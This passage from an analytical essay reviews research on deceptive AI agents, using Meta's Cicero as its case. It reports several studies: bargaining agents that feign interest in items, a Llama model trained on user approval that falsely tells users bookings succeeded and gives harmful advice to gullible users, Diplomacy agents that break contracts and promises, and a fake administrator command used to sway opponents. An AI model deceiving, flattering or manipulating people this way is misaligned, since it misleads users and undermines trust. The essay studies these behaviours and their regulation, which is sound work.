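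The evidence is weaker than the conclusion requires, because the researchers did not report how often each version of the agent feigned interest or how often people did. Asking for too much at first is also ordinary haggling. The opening offer contained no false statement, although it could easily have led the person to believe that the agent wanted the books.

The scores show more clearly what the pursuit of points did to the agents' behavior.

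| Agent negotiating with people | Average points, agent and person | Negotiations ending in a deal | Points when there was a deal, agent and person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 4.7 and 5.8 | 76.5% | 6.2 and 7.6 |
| Reinforcement learning | 4.3 and 5.0 | 67.3% | 6.4 and 7.5 |
| Rollouts | 5.2 and 5.4 | 72.1% | 7.1 and 7.4 |
| Both | 4.6 and 4.2 | 57.2% | 8.0 and 7.1 |

The agent with both changes got the best deals, but people walked away from it so often that its overall average was no better than the imitation agent's. It had practiced on a simulated partner that gave in to repeated demands, but real people often preferred getting nothing to giving in. Like Cicero, it was poor at predicting how its behavior would affect people's willingness to cooperate.

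*Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes a modern version of this approach, which trains a large language model directly on the results of its bargaining. Cicero had a separate planner, so its makers could require its messages to match the plan. A model that learns strategy and wording together has no separate plan to check its messages against, so a similar safeguard would be harder to build.

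### Training for approval

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tests how reward affects a general language model outside games. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which had already been through safety training and behaved well in most of their tests. Other language models played users who gave its replies a thumbs up or thumbs down. The researchers trained the model to make approved replies more likely and disapproved replies less likely, then repeated the process with the updated model.

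In one setting, the user asked for help booking a trip, but the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Simulated users tended to react badly when the model admitted the error. After training, the model told users that the booking had succeeded, or tried to talk them out of booking. Such harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds of training in settings where the original model had shown little of it.

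This is better evidence than the bargaining study for the role of the objective, because it compares the same model before and after training on a single kind of feedback. Long-term planning was not necessary either, since the model trained on conversations of only one or two exchanges and was rewarded for the immediate reaction.

The researchers then tried to prevent the deception. Adding standard safety examples helped little, even when they were as much as 75% of the training data. The researchers also had another language model remove harmful conversations before training. In the booking setting, this stopped the model from learning to falsely claim that bookings had succeeded, but it learned to steer users away from booking instead. The model was still rewarded for avoiding bad news, and the filter missed subtler ways of doing so.

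Checking Cicero's messages against its plan could leave a similar gap. But its language model did not learn from whether its messages passed the filters, so it could not adapt to the filters as the booking model did.

Williams and colleagues used simulated users and chose settings where they expected problems. Their results therefore show that training a model on user approval can teach it to deceive when deception earns approval, but not how often real users would reward deception.

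El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, made language models compete for an audience. Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote sales pitches for products, campaign messages for political candidates and social media posts about news stories. GPT-4o-mini played 20 audience members, who compared two messages and chose one. El and Zou then trained each writer to produce more messages like the winning ones. They tested each writer on 1,024 new products, candidates or stories and used GPT-4o to look for false claims in the messages.

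The table gives the percentage of messages with the problem named in the first column. One training method used only the winning messages, and the other also taught the model to predict what each audience member thought of them.

| Problem and model | Before training | Trained on winning messages | Also trained to predict the audience's thoughts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales, Qwen | 0.91% | 1.43% | 1.27% |
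| Misrepresentation in sales, Llama | 2.28% | 2.41% | 2.60% |
| Disinformation in campaigns, Qwen | 5.70% | 6.97% | 7.23% |
| Disinformation in campaigns, Llama | 5.08% | 6.41% | 6.41% |
| Disinformation in posts, Qwen | 1.66% | 3.97% | 4.79% |
| Disinformation in posts, Llama | 7.78% | 6.64% | 5.53% |

El and Zou emphasize the relative increases, the largest of which is 188.6%, where the share of Qwen's social media posts that failed the check rose from 1.66% to 4.79%. That is a large change for one kind of training to produce, especially since the models had instructions to stay truthful, but more than 95% of the posts still passed.

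Two of the results don't fit well with the idea that competition rewards deception. Llama's posts became more popular with the simulated audience while their rate of disinformation fell. After training on winning messages, Qwen misrepresented the product in about five more sales pitches per thousand, but its pitches won only 0.08 percentage points more often. The extra misrepresentation therefore brought almost no advantage, and may have been a side effect of a change in style. For example, one trained model described a watch case as silicone when the product description didn't mention the material. A model that has learned to sound specific could make that mistake without any specific pressure to deceive.

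In these three studies, training for results or approval often made agents more misleading, but the effect depended on how the audience responded. Llama had the same incentive to please readers in every task, and became less accurate only where less accurate messages did at least as well with readers.

### Predicting the listener

An agent that can predict how someone will react to a message can choose misleading messages more effectively. Cicero's value filter made such predictions to a limited extent. The rollouts in *Deal or No Deal?* went further by simulating the entire rest of the conversation and always picking the message with the highest value.

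As a side effect, the bargaining agent often began a message with "Deal" or "I agree" and then made a counteroffer. Lewis and colleagues suggest that this happened because the simulated partner had learned from the human conversations, where these phrases usually came near the end, when the other person had little left to negotiate. The agent therefore predicted that a counteroffer would do better after a show of agreement. Real people found this frustrating. Russia's false thank-you message exploited a similar weakness in Cicero's imitation model.

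The bargaining study can't fully separate this cause from the objective. Rollouts need an objective to rank the messages, and the agent trained by reinforcement learning could have learned its partner's habits without simulating them. The clearest example of feigned interest comes from an agent that used both reinforcement learning and rollouts.

Williams and colleagues found that an agent can learn to distinguish between listeners without a built-in model of them. In a therapy-like setting, they had only some simulated users reward harmful encouragement. Those users' descriptions hinted that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The trained model encouraged harmful behavior mainly with these users, even when they made up just 2% of the total, and gave everyone else appropriate advice. It also did no worse than the original model on standard tests for toxicity and *sycophancy*,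 the tendency to tell users what they want to hear.

Cicero's planner couldn't target people in this way, because it had no record of which players had believed it in earlier games.

The last column of El and Zou's table comes closest to testing the listener's role while holding the objective constant. Teaching a model to predict the audience's thoughts raised the rate of false claims in three of the six rows, lowered it in two and left one unchanged, so understanding the audience had no consistent effect on deception here. But unlike Cicero, the models made these predictions only during training and didn't use them afterward to choose among messages.

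Newer Diplomacy agents give more attention to other players' motives. *Richelieu* (2024) presents an agent built on language models that improves through self-play, and tests, among other things, whether the agent can infer other players' true intentions. This ability could help an agent guard against lies as well as tell them.

### Agreements that others can punish

Other players could enforce Cicero's promises only by turning against it later in the game. *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods*, published by DeepMind researchers two weeks after Cicero, tests what happens when agents reliably punish broken agreements. Its agents learned to play Diplomacy from human moves and then by reinforcement learning. They negotiate by offering each other contracts for the coming turn, without using ordinary language.

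The researchers used two kinds of contract. In a peace contract, each side agrees not to enter the other's territory or help anyone else to do so. The second kind fixes every order that both players will give. To find a suitable contract of this kind, an agent samples possible orders, simulates the results and looks for the contract with the highest

bargaining score = (gain to the first player) × (gain to the second player)

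where each gain is the increase in that player's chance of winning compared with having no deal. A contract that adds two percentage points for each player has a score of 4, while one that adds three for one player and one for the other has a score of 3. The agents therefore look for balanced deals. Cicero instead asked for whatever suited it best among the moves it considered plausible.

Agents that always kept their contracts won up to 2.49 times as often as agents that couldn't negotiate. The researchers then introduced agents that could break their word. A *Simple Deviator* agrees to contracts like any other agent but ignores them when it chooses its orders. A *Conditional Deviator* works in four steps:

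- it negotiates exactly as an honest agent would;
- it assumes that its partner will keep the contract, and simulates the coming turn for many possible orders of its own;
- it finds its best orders overall and its best orders among those that the contract allows;
- it breaks the contract if doing so gives a higher chance of winning, however small the difference.

Conditional Deviators won two to three times as often as agents that kept their contracts. They had no dialogue to imitate and no component for planning lies. They considered breaking a contract only after agreeing to it, so they didn't choose contracts they planned to break. Their broken agreements therefore resemble Cicero's abandoned promises, and came from maximizing the chance of winning when nothing forced the agents to keep their contracts.

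The researchers tried two defenses. A *Binary Negotiator* refuses any further contract with a player who has broken one. A *Sanctioning Agent* goes further and, for the rest of the game, chooses the orders with the highest

own chance of winning − α × deviator's chance of winning

where α is set to 1, so that hurting the deviator counts as much as helping itself.

As an invented example, suppose Italy breaks a contract with Austria. Austria can pursue its own interests, which gives it a 16% chance of winning and Italy 20%, or attack Italy, which gives Austria 14% and Italy 12%. An ordinary agent would choose the first option. A Sanctioning Agent would subtract Italy's chance from Austria's, getting 16 − 20 = −4 for the first option and 14 − 12 = 2 for the second, and attack. This lowers Austria's chance of winning by two percentage points and Italy's by eight, which could easily be more than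 Italy gained by breaking the contract.

When Sanctioning Agents were in the majority, they won much more often than Conditional Deviators. But the Conditional Deviators kept breaking contracts, because their method could not account for the punishment. The researchers built a *Learned Deviator* to see what an agent that could account for it would do. It keeps its contracts until the immediate gain from breaking one is above a set threshold and the other players' ability to retaliate is below another. The researchers tried many pairs of thresholds in games against six Sanctioning Agents and selected the pair that won most often.

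The best Learned Deviator kept 99.8% of its peace contracts and 99.7% of those that fixed both players' orders. With peace contracts, it won only 1.7% more often than the Sanctioning Agents. When it broke a contract, it did so on turn 82 on average, in games that averaged 101 turns. It won 53.1% of the games in which it broke one. Punishment made it more reliable, but its objective was still to win rather than to be honest.

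This comparison separates the penalty for breaking a promise from the agent's ability to foresee that penalty. Cicero's human opponents did retaliate, but its value function couldn't distinguish an attack that broke a promise from one that didn't. Opponents who retaliated more harshly would have lowered Cicero's score without making it more reliable, because it would still have underestimated the penalty, much as the Conditional Deviators did.

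A more recent study with language models supports the same conclusion, though less directly. *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (2026) had agents in a game about shared resources announce their next move, then compared the announcements with what they did. The share of false announcements was 44% when agents had no permission to lie and 65% when they did. Giving the agents a memory of their neighbors left these rates largely unchanged. Memory makes it possible to punish liars but doesn't guarantee that they will be punished, and nobody had trained these agents on the results of lying to players who remembered.

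The DeepMind researchers found that a population of Sanctioning Agents was not fully stable, because punishment also disadvantages the agent that carries it out. An individual agent could do better by leaving the punishment to others, and the protection would then gradually weaken.

### What human conversation contributes

The contract experiments also show that agents can break agreements without having learned from human conversation. Human influence is still possible, since the agents' training began with moves by human players, some of whom had presumably betrayed their allies. But the Conditional Deviator decides whether to break a contract by explicitly comparing two estimates, and the same comparison would favor betrayal wherever those estimates came from.

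Training an agent on honest conversations doesn't prevent it from deceiving either. The people in the bargaining data were mostly honest, but agents that pursued points still feigned interest in items that were worth nothing to them. Imitation can also produce falsehoods that don't serve any objective, as it probably did when Cicero mentioned a girlfriend.

Human conversation mainly affects how agents deceive. An agent can exploit a phrase like "I agree" only if people have already given it a meaning that listeners rely on. A contract breaker in DeepMind's experiments could mislead others only by accepting a contract, while an agent trained on millions of human messages can also apologize, invent an excuse or appeal to a shared enemy.

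Nobody has tested this cause on its own by training two otherwise identical agents, one on honest conversations and the other on deceptive ones. Meta removed likely lies from its training data, but this affected only the model that labeled messages, so it was not such a test.

### General models in the same game

*Democratizing Diplomacy* tested ordinary language models with no specific training in Diplomacy. Duffy and colleagues gave the models a written description of the board, a list of possible orders and a record of recent messages, and had them negotiate and play. In the main test, the model under study played France in 20 games against six copies of a smaller model, Devstral-Small.

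The researchers measured reliability by tracking the promises that four models made in eight games each. One copy of GPT-4o identified the promises, and another compared them with the orders that followed. The table gives the percentage of each kind of promise that the models broke.

| Model | To support another unit | To attack together | To stay out of a conflict | To refrain from attacking or to protect |
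|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 65.8% | 59.8% | 10.4% | 18.9% |
| Kimi-K2 | 71.8% | 61.6% | 29.9% | 49.3% |
| Qwen3 | 74.4% | 62.3% | 25.3% | 34.1% |
| Mistral-Small | 76.0% | 78.1% | 23.2% | 28.7% |

Across all promises, the average rate ranged from 35.2% for Gemini-2.5-Flash to 51.2% for Kimi-K2. These figures can't be compared directly with Cicero's rate of broken commitments, which was a percentage of all messages, not of promises. Duffy and colleagues had no human players for comparison.

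The rates of broken promises also reflect a good deal of incompetence. Duffy and colleagues suggest that the models broke the promises that would have limited them most and kept the ones that were easy to keep. But a support order works only if it matches another player's move exactly, whereas a player can keep a promise of neutrality by doing nothing. Many of the models gave hold orders more than half the time and rarely used support orders, and the game rejected between 6% and 14% of their orders as invalid. A model that sincerely promised support could easily have failed to provide it.

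Forgetting may also have contributed. Each model had to write itself a summary of the negotiations because, according to the prompt, it would not see the full log when it chose its orders. If the summary left out a promise, the model could betray another player by accident. The judging was also imperfect. In a check on 50 messages, different runs of the judge agreed 84% of the time, which is only moderate agreement after allowing for chance.

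The differences between models are more informative than the overall rates because all four faced the same prompts and judges. Kimi-K2 and Gemini-2.5-Flash played about equally well, with game scores of 40.6 and 39.5, yet had the highest and lowest betrayal rates. Kimi-K2 made more promises to attack together, which every model often broke, but this explains only a small part of the gap. If it had made the same mix of promises as Gemini, it would still have broken about 48% of them. Mistral-Small was much weaker, with a score of 31.1, and its rate, adjusted the same way, was about 46%. Playing better didn't go with betraying more among these models, though four are too few to establish a trend.

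One of Kimi-K2's games shows what such a betrayal could look like. Playing France, it ordered Italy in 1906 to withdraw two armies, and offered in return to move an army away to Tuscany and discuss a demilitarized zone. Italy, played by a weaker model, complied. In the spring of 1908 France invaded. It wrote in its private diary that the army in Tuscany was in a position to threaten Italy and that moving it to Rome would prepare further expansion. In the entry, France described the attack as an opportunity, but we can't tell from this whether it had already planned the attack when it made the offer.

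Every's *AI Diplomacy*, an account of a public contest among 18 models, describes a similar contrast between two strong systems. OpenAI's o3 schemed against and manipulated other models, while Anthropic's Claude often chose peace over victory. The account gives impressions instead of counts. If these impressions are accurate, the two systems differed in how readily they deceived despite having the same rules and stated goal, probably because their developers had trained them differently.

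These models had no Diplomacy training, but the standard prompt told each one to achieve world domination and to "expand aggressively". The request for a summary also asked whether the model intended to fulfil its agreements, which implied that breaking them was an option. *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (2025) notes that a prompt alone can shift a language model's negotiating from cooperative to adversarial. These models therefore differed from Cicero in how they got their goal, but the goal was largely the same.

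*Age of LLM* (2026) uses a more neutral prompt, which contains only the rules of a two-player strategy game. About 28% of the messages that losing models sent on their final turn contained threats or boasts, and for two of the models the figure was close to 50%. The models also announced that they were building strategic weapons much less often than they announced other routine actions, although nobody had told them to hide it. This resembles the effect of Cicero's value filter, but no filter was involved. The researchers do not claim that the models were deliberately keeping a secret. Even this prompt, however, defines what counts as winning.

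A broken announcement could be an honest change of plan rather than deception, as it could with Cicero. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026) tries to tell the two apart in nine language models by examining the reasoning that each wrote before acting. It grades 20,428 broken announcements on a five-point scale. The lowest grade means the reasoning doesn't mention the announcement, and the highest means it includes strategic points, such as that nobody will be able to see the breach. Cicero's critics lacked this kind of record, though a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its decision. Williams and colleagues found that after training, their model's reasoning nearly always justified harmful advice as good for the user.

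### Whether ability matters more than the objective

All of these agents had some reason to mislead others, and almost any goal that depends on other people will sometimes give an agent such a reason. If the incentive is nearly always present, it can't explain why some systems deceive successfully and others don't. The difference would then come from ability, meaning whether a system can recognize the opportunity and write something that people will believe.

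Comparisons between older and newer language models support this. According to *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the field, GPT-4 could carry out deceptive strategies in tests where an earlier GPT-3 model failed even simple scenarios. In Hoodwinked, a game with a hidden killer, GPT-4 got away with killing more often than smaller models did. *Hidden in Plain Text* (2026) suggests that language models now deceive better than people do in Mafia, another game of hidden roles. In these games, every player in a given role has the same goal, so differences in success must come from something other than the goal.

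There is also a theoretical reason to expect a threshold. The review cites the view that to deceive someone on purpose, a system must understand that they can hold false beliefs and make creating one a step in its plan. A system without that understanding could still say false things, but only by accident or habit. On this view, a weak system is mostly harmless even if its objective is bad, while a strong one can find deceptive strategies under objectives that look innocent.

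Ability may also matter for defending against deception. *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that models trained to reason are often good at producing deception but worse at detecting it. If so, more capable agents wouldn't automatically keep each other honest, since they can punish only the lies they notice. In one experiment, Duffy and colleagues instructed several models to win over hostile opponents by various methods. Lies succeeded in 11% of cases, and messages containing a fake administrator command in 31%. The opponents were all copies of Mistral-Small, so stronger models might have resisted better.

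This argument's main weakness is that it mostly concerns how well a system deceives, and a system that can deceive may still not do so. Kimi-K2 and Gemini-2.5-Flash were about equally skilled but differed widely in how often they broke promises. Williams and colleagues started with a mostly well-behaved model, and after a few rounds of training it lied about bookings. The training did not make the model larger or teach it anything new about the world, and its ability can hardly have changed much in so few rounds.

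The bargaining agents count against the idea of a threshold. The network that read and wrote their messages had a hidden layer of only 128 units, and they had learned English from a few thousand short conversations about books, hats and balls. They were far less capable in general than the GPT-3 model that failed the simple deception tests, yet they feigned interest in worthless items and gained from it. A narrow agent can apparently find a misleading tactic by trial and error if its objective rewards the result, even without a general understanding of false beliefs. Those who consider such an understanding essential could reply that this isn't deception in the full sense, which is again the dispute over definitions.

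Comparisons between generations of models are also confounded, because a newer model is usually larger, has learned from more text and has gone through different training afterward. The review says it is unclear which of these explains the jump between GPT-3 and GPT-4. The later training often rewards replies that people like, so some of the apparent effect of ability may come from the training objective.

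Research on political persuasion gives some reason to suspect that what a model is trained to do affects whether it deceives more than its size does. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg and colleagues found that training models to persuade, and prompting them to do so, raised their persuasiveness more than making them larger did. The methods that made the models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. However, an inaccurate claim need not be deceptive, and persuading someone about politics is different from breaking a promise.

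On this evidence, the objective has more influence than ability on whether an agent deceives, while ability has more influence on which deceptions it can use and how often they work. Ability could still matter more in practice, because the bargaining agents' tactic was useful in only one kind of negotiation, whereas a general model can look for chances to deceive in any conversation, including many that its developers never tested.

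A better experiment would vary both causes together. Researchers could train models of several sizes from the same family, either to imitate people or to win, and record their plans as they all play the same game against the same opponents. Williams and colleagues came closest when they repeated their training on Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters. Harmful behavior increased after training in these models too, including the largest. However, the researchers had adjusted their method less carefully for Gemma and regard those results as a lower bound, so the comparison can't establish whether the larger models were more prone to deceive.

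## What a narrow domain limits and what it does not

The bargaining agents in *Deal or No Deal?* could only divide up books, hats and balls, yet they still found a way to mislead people. Even so, the fact that a system can do only one thing may seem a good reason not to worry about manipulation. The reasoning might go like this:

- Narrow systems are tools.
- Tools do not pursue goals through people.
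- Therefore, narrow systems pose no risk of manipulation.

Cicero is a good test of this argument because it could play only one game, but it could hardly win that game without other people's help.

### Who holds the premises

Few writers, if any, defend the whole argument, but some come close to parts of it. Holden Karnofsky did so in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, published in 2012 when he was helping to run the charity evaluator GiveWell. His example of a tool was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one for the user to accept or ignore. He argued that it has no overall quantity to maximize and so no reason to "trick" anyone. He wrote that every application he knew of worked in essentially the same way, including specialized AI such as the chess program Rybka.

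This is close to both premises, but Karnofsky allowed for exceptions. He noted that some programs could run in an "agent mode", as IBM's Watson did on the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. He also didn't think that a tool had to be narrow. His main point was that even an AI far more intelligent than people could run as a tool, and would be much safer that way.

Keep The Future Human's *Engineering the future* (2025) argues that people should build tools instead of AI that is autonomous, general and highly capable all at once. It counts systems that are "capable but narrow and very controllable" among the least problematic, citing DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo as an example. But it also warns that tools aren't inherently safe, and names personalized persuasion and manipulation as a significant threat from the kinds of AI it would allow.

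The view that deception is less risky in special-use systems appears mostly in the work of people who disagree with it. Park and colleagues describe the reasoning behind it, that Cicero is ostensibly only good for Diplomacy, and call the view mistaken. Meta came close to this view in 2024 when it replied that it had trained the models solely to play Diplomacy, although it didn't say that such systems pose no risk.

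### Where the argument fails

Karnofsky distinguishes a tool from an agent by their instructions. Both calculate which action would maximize some quantity, given the available data. A tool then shows a person the calculation, including the action's likely effects and other good options, while an agent carries out the action.

By this test, Cicero was an agent. Its planner calculated which orders to submit, its value filter estimated the value of each candidate message, and nobody reviewed either calculation before Cicero acted on it. A system can therefore be narrow and still be an agent, so the first premise is false.

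Karnofsky could reply that Cicero didn't have to be an agent. He argued that programmers can turn an agent into a tool if the calculation is a separate step, as it was in Cicero. Meta could have built an adviser that displayed the best orders and messages and left the decisions to a human player.

This would have done little to protect the other players. Suppose the adviser shows the person playing Italy eight possible messages to Austria, each with its estimated value. Italy plans to attack Vienna, and the message with the highest estimate is a false promise to stay in Tyrolia. The adviser hasn't tricked the Italian player, who can see the whole calculation. But if that player sends the message, they deceive Austria just as Cicero would have. Karnofsky's claim is about whether a tool would deceive its user, but in Diplomacy the people at risk are the other players.

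*Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* lists objections that apply to the second premise too. One is that a tool's answers might manipulate its users into asking easier questions. This seems unlikely for a Diplomacy adviser whose training didn't depend on users' reactions. Another is that people can misuse a tool that is safe in itself, as the Italian player would.

### How much agency Cicero had

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, rate AI agents from 0 to 5 on four separate scales. *Autonomy* is the ability to act without outside direction. *Efficacy* combines how much an agent can change its environment with how much that environment matters to people. *Goal complexity* covers how many subgoals an agent can handle and how hard they are to balance. *Generality* is the range of tasks an agent can perform.

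The paper cites Cicero but doesn't rate it. The table lists the paper's ratings of four other systems, plus an estimate for Cicero based on the paper's definitions.

| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Cicero (estimate) | 3 | 1 or 2 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
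| Waymo self-driving car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

The Waymo car shows why it helps to rate generality separately from autonomy and impact. It can do far fewer things than ChatGPT-3.5, but it has more autonomy and a much greater direct effect on the world.

Most of Cicero's ratings follow from AlphaGo's. Both systems chose their moves without oversight, but people had to start their games and deal with technical problems. Each had a single goal that required a complex sequence of actions, and each could play only one game.

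Cicero's efficacy is harder to rate. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel distinguish *simulated* environments, which have controlled boundaries and can often be reset, from *mediated* ones, where an agent affects the outside world only through people. A Diplomacy board is simulated, which would give Cicero the same rating as AlphaGo. But they treat ChatGPT-3.5's environment as mediated because its replies can influence how people think and decide. Cicero's messages could do this too, which would make its efficacy 2.

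AlphaGo could not communicate with its opponents, while Cicero negotiated with 82 people. Their ratings still differ by at most one point, because efficacy measures how much change an agent can cause, not whether it does so by persuading people. The scales help separate narrowness from agency, but they don't measure how manipulative a system is. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel describe the efficacy ratings as heuristics.

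Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023), in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, associate agency with four other characteristics:

- underspecification, or how far a system can reach a goal without instructions on how to do it;
- directness of impact, or how far it affects the world without a person intervening;
- goal-directedness, or how far it acts as if its makers had designed it to achieve a measurable objective;
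- long-term planning, or how far its decisions depend on one another or on predictions about the distant future.

Cicero had a good deal of the first two, since it found its own strategies and nobody approved its orders or messages. Its planner was strongly goal-directed, but its language model mostly imitated people.

Cicero's long-term planning is the most doubtful point. Chan and colleagues use Cicero as an example of systems that can pursue goals requiring "long-horizon planning" by interacting with people. But Cicero planned further ahead in its moves than in its messages. Its value function estimated the final score, so each choice of orders took the rest of the game into account, but Cicero ignored how its messages might affect later relationships.

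Cicero lacked some features that could make an agent more dangerous. Its goal was a score that depended only on the current game, so befriending a player to get help in a later game, for example, had no value in its planning. It kept no record of its opponents between games. It could only send messages and submit orders, so it couldn't search for information about a player or contact them outside the game.

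### How narrow its language was

The rules of Diplomacy limited Cicero to legal orders, but its messages could contain almost any text, so Meta's team had to use filters to keep them within bounds. Its language model had learned from the internet before it learned from Diplomacy players, and it was writing to real people.

Brown and colleagues discuss several possible harms unrelated to the game. One was that a language model might reveal private information from its training data. To prevent this, webDiplomacy automatically removed identifying details before releasing the messages to Meta, and the team verified the method on 100 games that people had redacted by hand. Another was abusive language. The team's filters stopped most, but not all, of it in experiments with people.

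Cicero also tended to refer to other players as "he". The researchers found that masculine pronouns made up 75% of the uses of nine common pronouns in the training data, and feminine ones 1%. They warned that this could lead Cicero to misgender players or reinforce stereotypes about who plays board games. Here, training on a single hobby probably contributed to the problem.

None of these harms required a plan or a goal. They could occur because Cicero was writing to people, however narrow the game was.

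### Limits on harm and limits on skill

A narrow domain may limit how much harm a system can do without limiting its skill within that domain. Cicero had no skill outside Diplomacy, but its specialization probably helped it within the game. Its value function only had to judge Diplomacy positions, and its language model could learn from millions of messages about them. The harm was limited mainly because little was at stake. If Cicero deceived the person playing Austria, they might lose Vienna and waste two hours, but the next game would start with a new board.

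Suppose a company used the same methods to train a system that could only sell pension plans. Its possible actions would be offers to customers, and its value function would estimate the company's profit. It would presumably get the same generality rating as Cicero on Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale. But it could do far more harm, because a customer who believed a false reassurance could lose their savings.

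Some real systems are narrow but reach a very large number of people. Chan and colleagues discuss the recommendation systems that choose what social media users see. By 2023, Facebook alone had almost three billion users, and companies including YouTube and Meta had used reinforcement learning in their recommendation systems. Research had found that training such systems for long-term results gives them an incentive to change users' preferences or beliefs. For example, a system might increase the time people spend on a site by making them more interested in whatever keeps them there.

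This is good evidence that a narrow system can have both an incentive to manipulate people and the means to reach them. It is weaker evidence of actual harm because, as Chan and colleagues note, studies disagree about many of the effects people attribute to social media, such as political polarization.

Narrowness has some value as a safeguard. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel argue that highly specialized agents are unlikely to cause problems across many sectors at once, while a general agent may behave unexpectedly in situations nobody anticipated. An agent built to sell pensions couldn't also interfere in an election. Its developers would know where to look for harm and could test it with typical customers. But this would help only if they ran the tests and were willing to give up sales that depended on deception.

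### Whether the method transfers

Even if Cicero itself could do little harm, someone might use its methods elsewhere. In its launch announcement, Meta AI said that Cicero could only play Diplomacy, but that the technology was "relevant to many real world applications". Its examples were an assistant that could teach someone a skill over a long conversation, and video game characters that could understand a player's motivations and adapt to them.

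Brown and colleagues, who had raised both the teaching example and the possibility of fraud, noted that making a system follow someone's intentions may be undesirable if those intentions are harmful. They called for further research before anyone deployed such technology in the real world.

The way Cicero used intents shows why their concern was reasonable. The team gave the language model Cicero's real plan, but according to their supplement, an intent can come from any procedure. Someone with access to the model could give it a false plan, and it would write messages to match. Cicero's honesty therefore depended partly on how Meta chose to use the model. *Engineering the future* similarly warns that if developers release a powerful AI system for anyone to modify, people can probably remove its safeguards. Meta AI kept some control over Cicero's model by offering access only on request.

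Park and colleagues argue that research on systems like Cicero can contribute to deceptive products and open-source models, so it needs oversight even if the system only plays a game. They suggest that Cicero's successors might advise politicians and business leaders. If these systems favored deceptive strategies, they could make politics and business more dishonest, even if the companies that bought them didn't intend it.

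They also propose that regulators treat any AI system capable of deception, including special-use systems, as high-risk or unacceptable by default. Developers of high-risk systems would have to test them regularly for deception and log their outputs.

Park and colleagues suggest that an ethics board could have asked whether Diplomacy was the right game for studying cooperation, and might have led Meta to choose a cooperative one instead. Brown and colleagues support the choice of Diplomacy by citing researchers who argue that people's interests rarely align perfectly, so AI systems also need to learn to cooperate when their interests partly conflict with others'. A purely cooperative game would have been safer but would have left out trust, bargaining and broken commitments, which are among the hardest parts of real cooperation. An ethics board could still have required Meta to tell players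 about the bot or to record its plans.

The main objection to Park and colleagues' view is that a system trained only for Diplomacy can't be used for anything else. This is largely true of the trained system. To make it sell pensions, a developer would have to replace most of its trained parts and collect many sales conversations. Self-play would also be difficult, because no simple set of rules determines how a customer's life turns out after buying a pension.

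The value filter would be easier to adapt, because it mainly needs a prediction of how the recipient will respond. Predicting whether a scam victim will pay is much simpler than predicting which of the enormous number of possible orders a Diplomacy player will choose. But choosing messages by their predicted results was not new in 2022, since the bargaining agents had done it in 2017. Someone planning a scam today would also have little reason to start with Cicero, because general language models can discuss almost anything and developers can train them directly on results.

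Park and colleagues' argument for oversight is therefore stronger as a rule for future research than as a judgment of how much danger Cicero itself added. Their claim that such research would spread deceptive products was a prediction, and the methods can also help people defend themselves against deception, as the lie detector in *Should I Trust You?* did within Diplomacy.

### What the EU's AI Act would cover

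The European Union adopted its AI Act in 2024, two years after Cicero's league games, so the Act did not apply to them. Its rules do show how the law would treat a similar system now. Some depend on what a system does to people, and others on how general the underlying model is.

Article 5 of the EU AI Act bans certain uses of AI and has applied since February 2025. It covers systems that use purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behavior by seriously impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The technique must lead someone to a decision they would not otherwise have made, in a way that causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. Cicero might meet some of these conditions if it tricked Austria into leaving Vienna empty, but losing a game is hardly significant harm. A narrow AI system that sells pensions could meet all of them if it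 deceived customers into risking their savings, and its narrowness would not exempt it.

Since August 2026, Article 50 of the EU AI Act has required providers to ensure that people know when they are interacting directly with an AI system, unless this is obvious. *How the EU AI Act Seeks to Establish an Epistemic Environment* reports the European Commission's explanation that this lets people make an informed choice about whether to continue. The rule would apply to a commercial version of Cicero, which talks directly to people and can pass for a human player, even if no one showed that it had lied or harmed anyone.

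The duties for general-purpose AI models, which began to apply in August 2025, cover only models that display significant generality and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. Cicero's fine-tuned language model would almost certainly fall outside this definition.

The strictest of these duties apply to models that pose a "systemic risk", which the Act presumes if training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. A common estimate is that training takes about six operations per parameter for each token of text. A model with Cicero's 2.7 billion parameters would therefore reach the threshold only after training on

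10²⁵ / (6 × 2.7 × 10⁹) ≈ 600 trillion tokens

which is far more text than developers used for any model of that period. A small, specialized system could be very persuasive without coming anywhere near this threshold.

The table compares how these rules would apply to a commercial version of Cicero and to the pension seller, assuming both used small, specialized models.

| Rule | What it depends on | Commercial Cicero | Pension seller |
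|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on manipulative techniques | Method, effect on decisions and significant harm | Probably not covered | Covered if it deceived customers into serious losses |
| Duty to disclose that it is an AI | Direct interaction with people | Covered | Covered |
| Duties for general-purpose models | Generality, and scale for the strictest duties | Not covered | Not covered |

If a company built either system on a large general-purpose model, that model's provider would have separate duties. Releasing the system under a free and open-source license would not exempt it from the ban or the disclosure rule.

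The Act also has a category of high-risk systems, defined largely by intended use, such as hiring. Playing Diplomacy is not on the list. Under Park and colleagues' proposal, a system's ability to deceive would be enough to put it in this category. The Act does make some allowance for narrowness. According to *How the EU AI Act Seeks to Establish an Epistemic Environment*, the Act does not treat a system as a significant risk if it performs a "narrow procedural task" and does not profile people. That would cover a program that sorts incoming documents, but not one that negotiates with job applicants, even if it could do nothing else.

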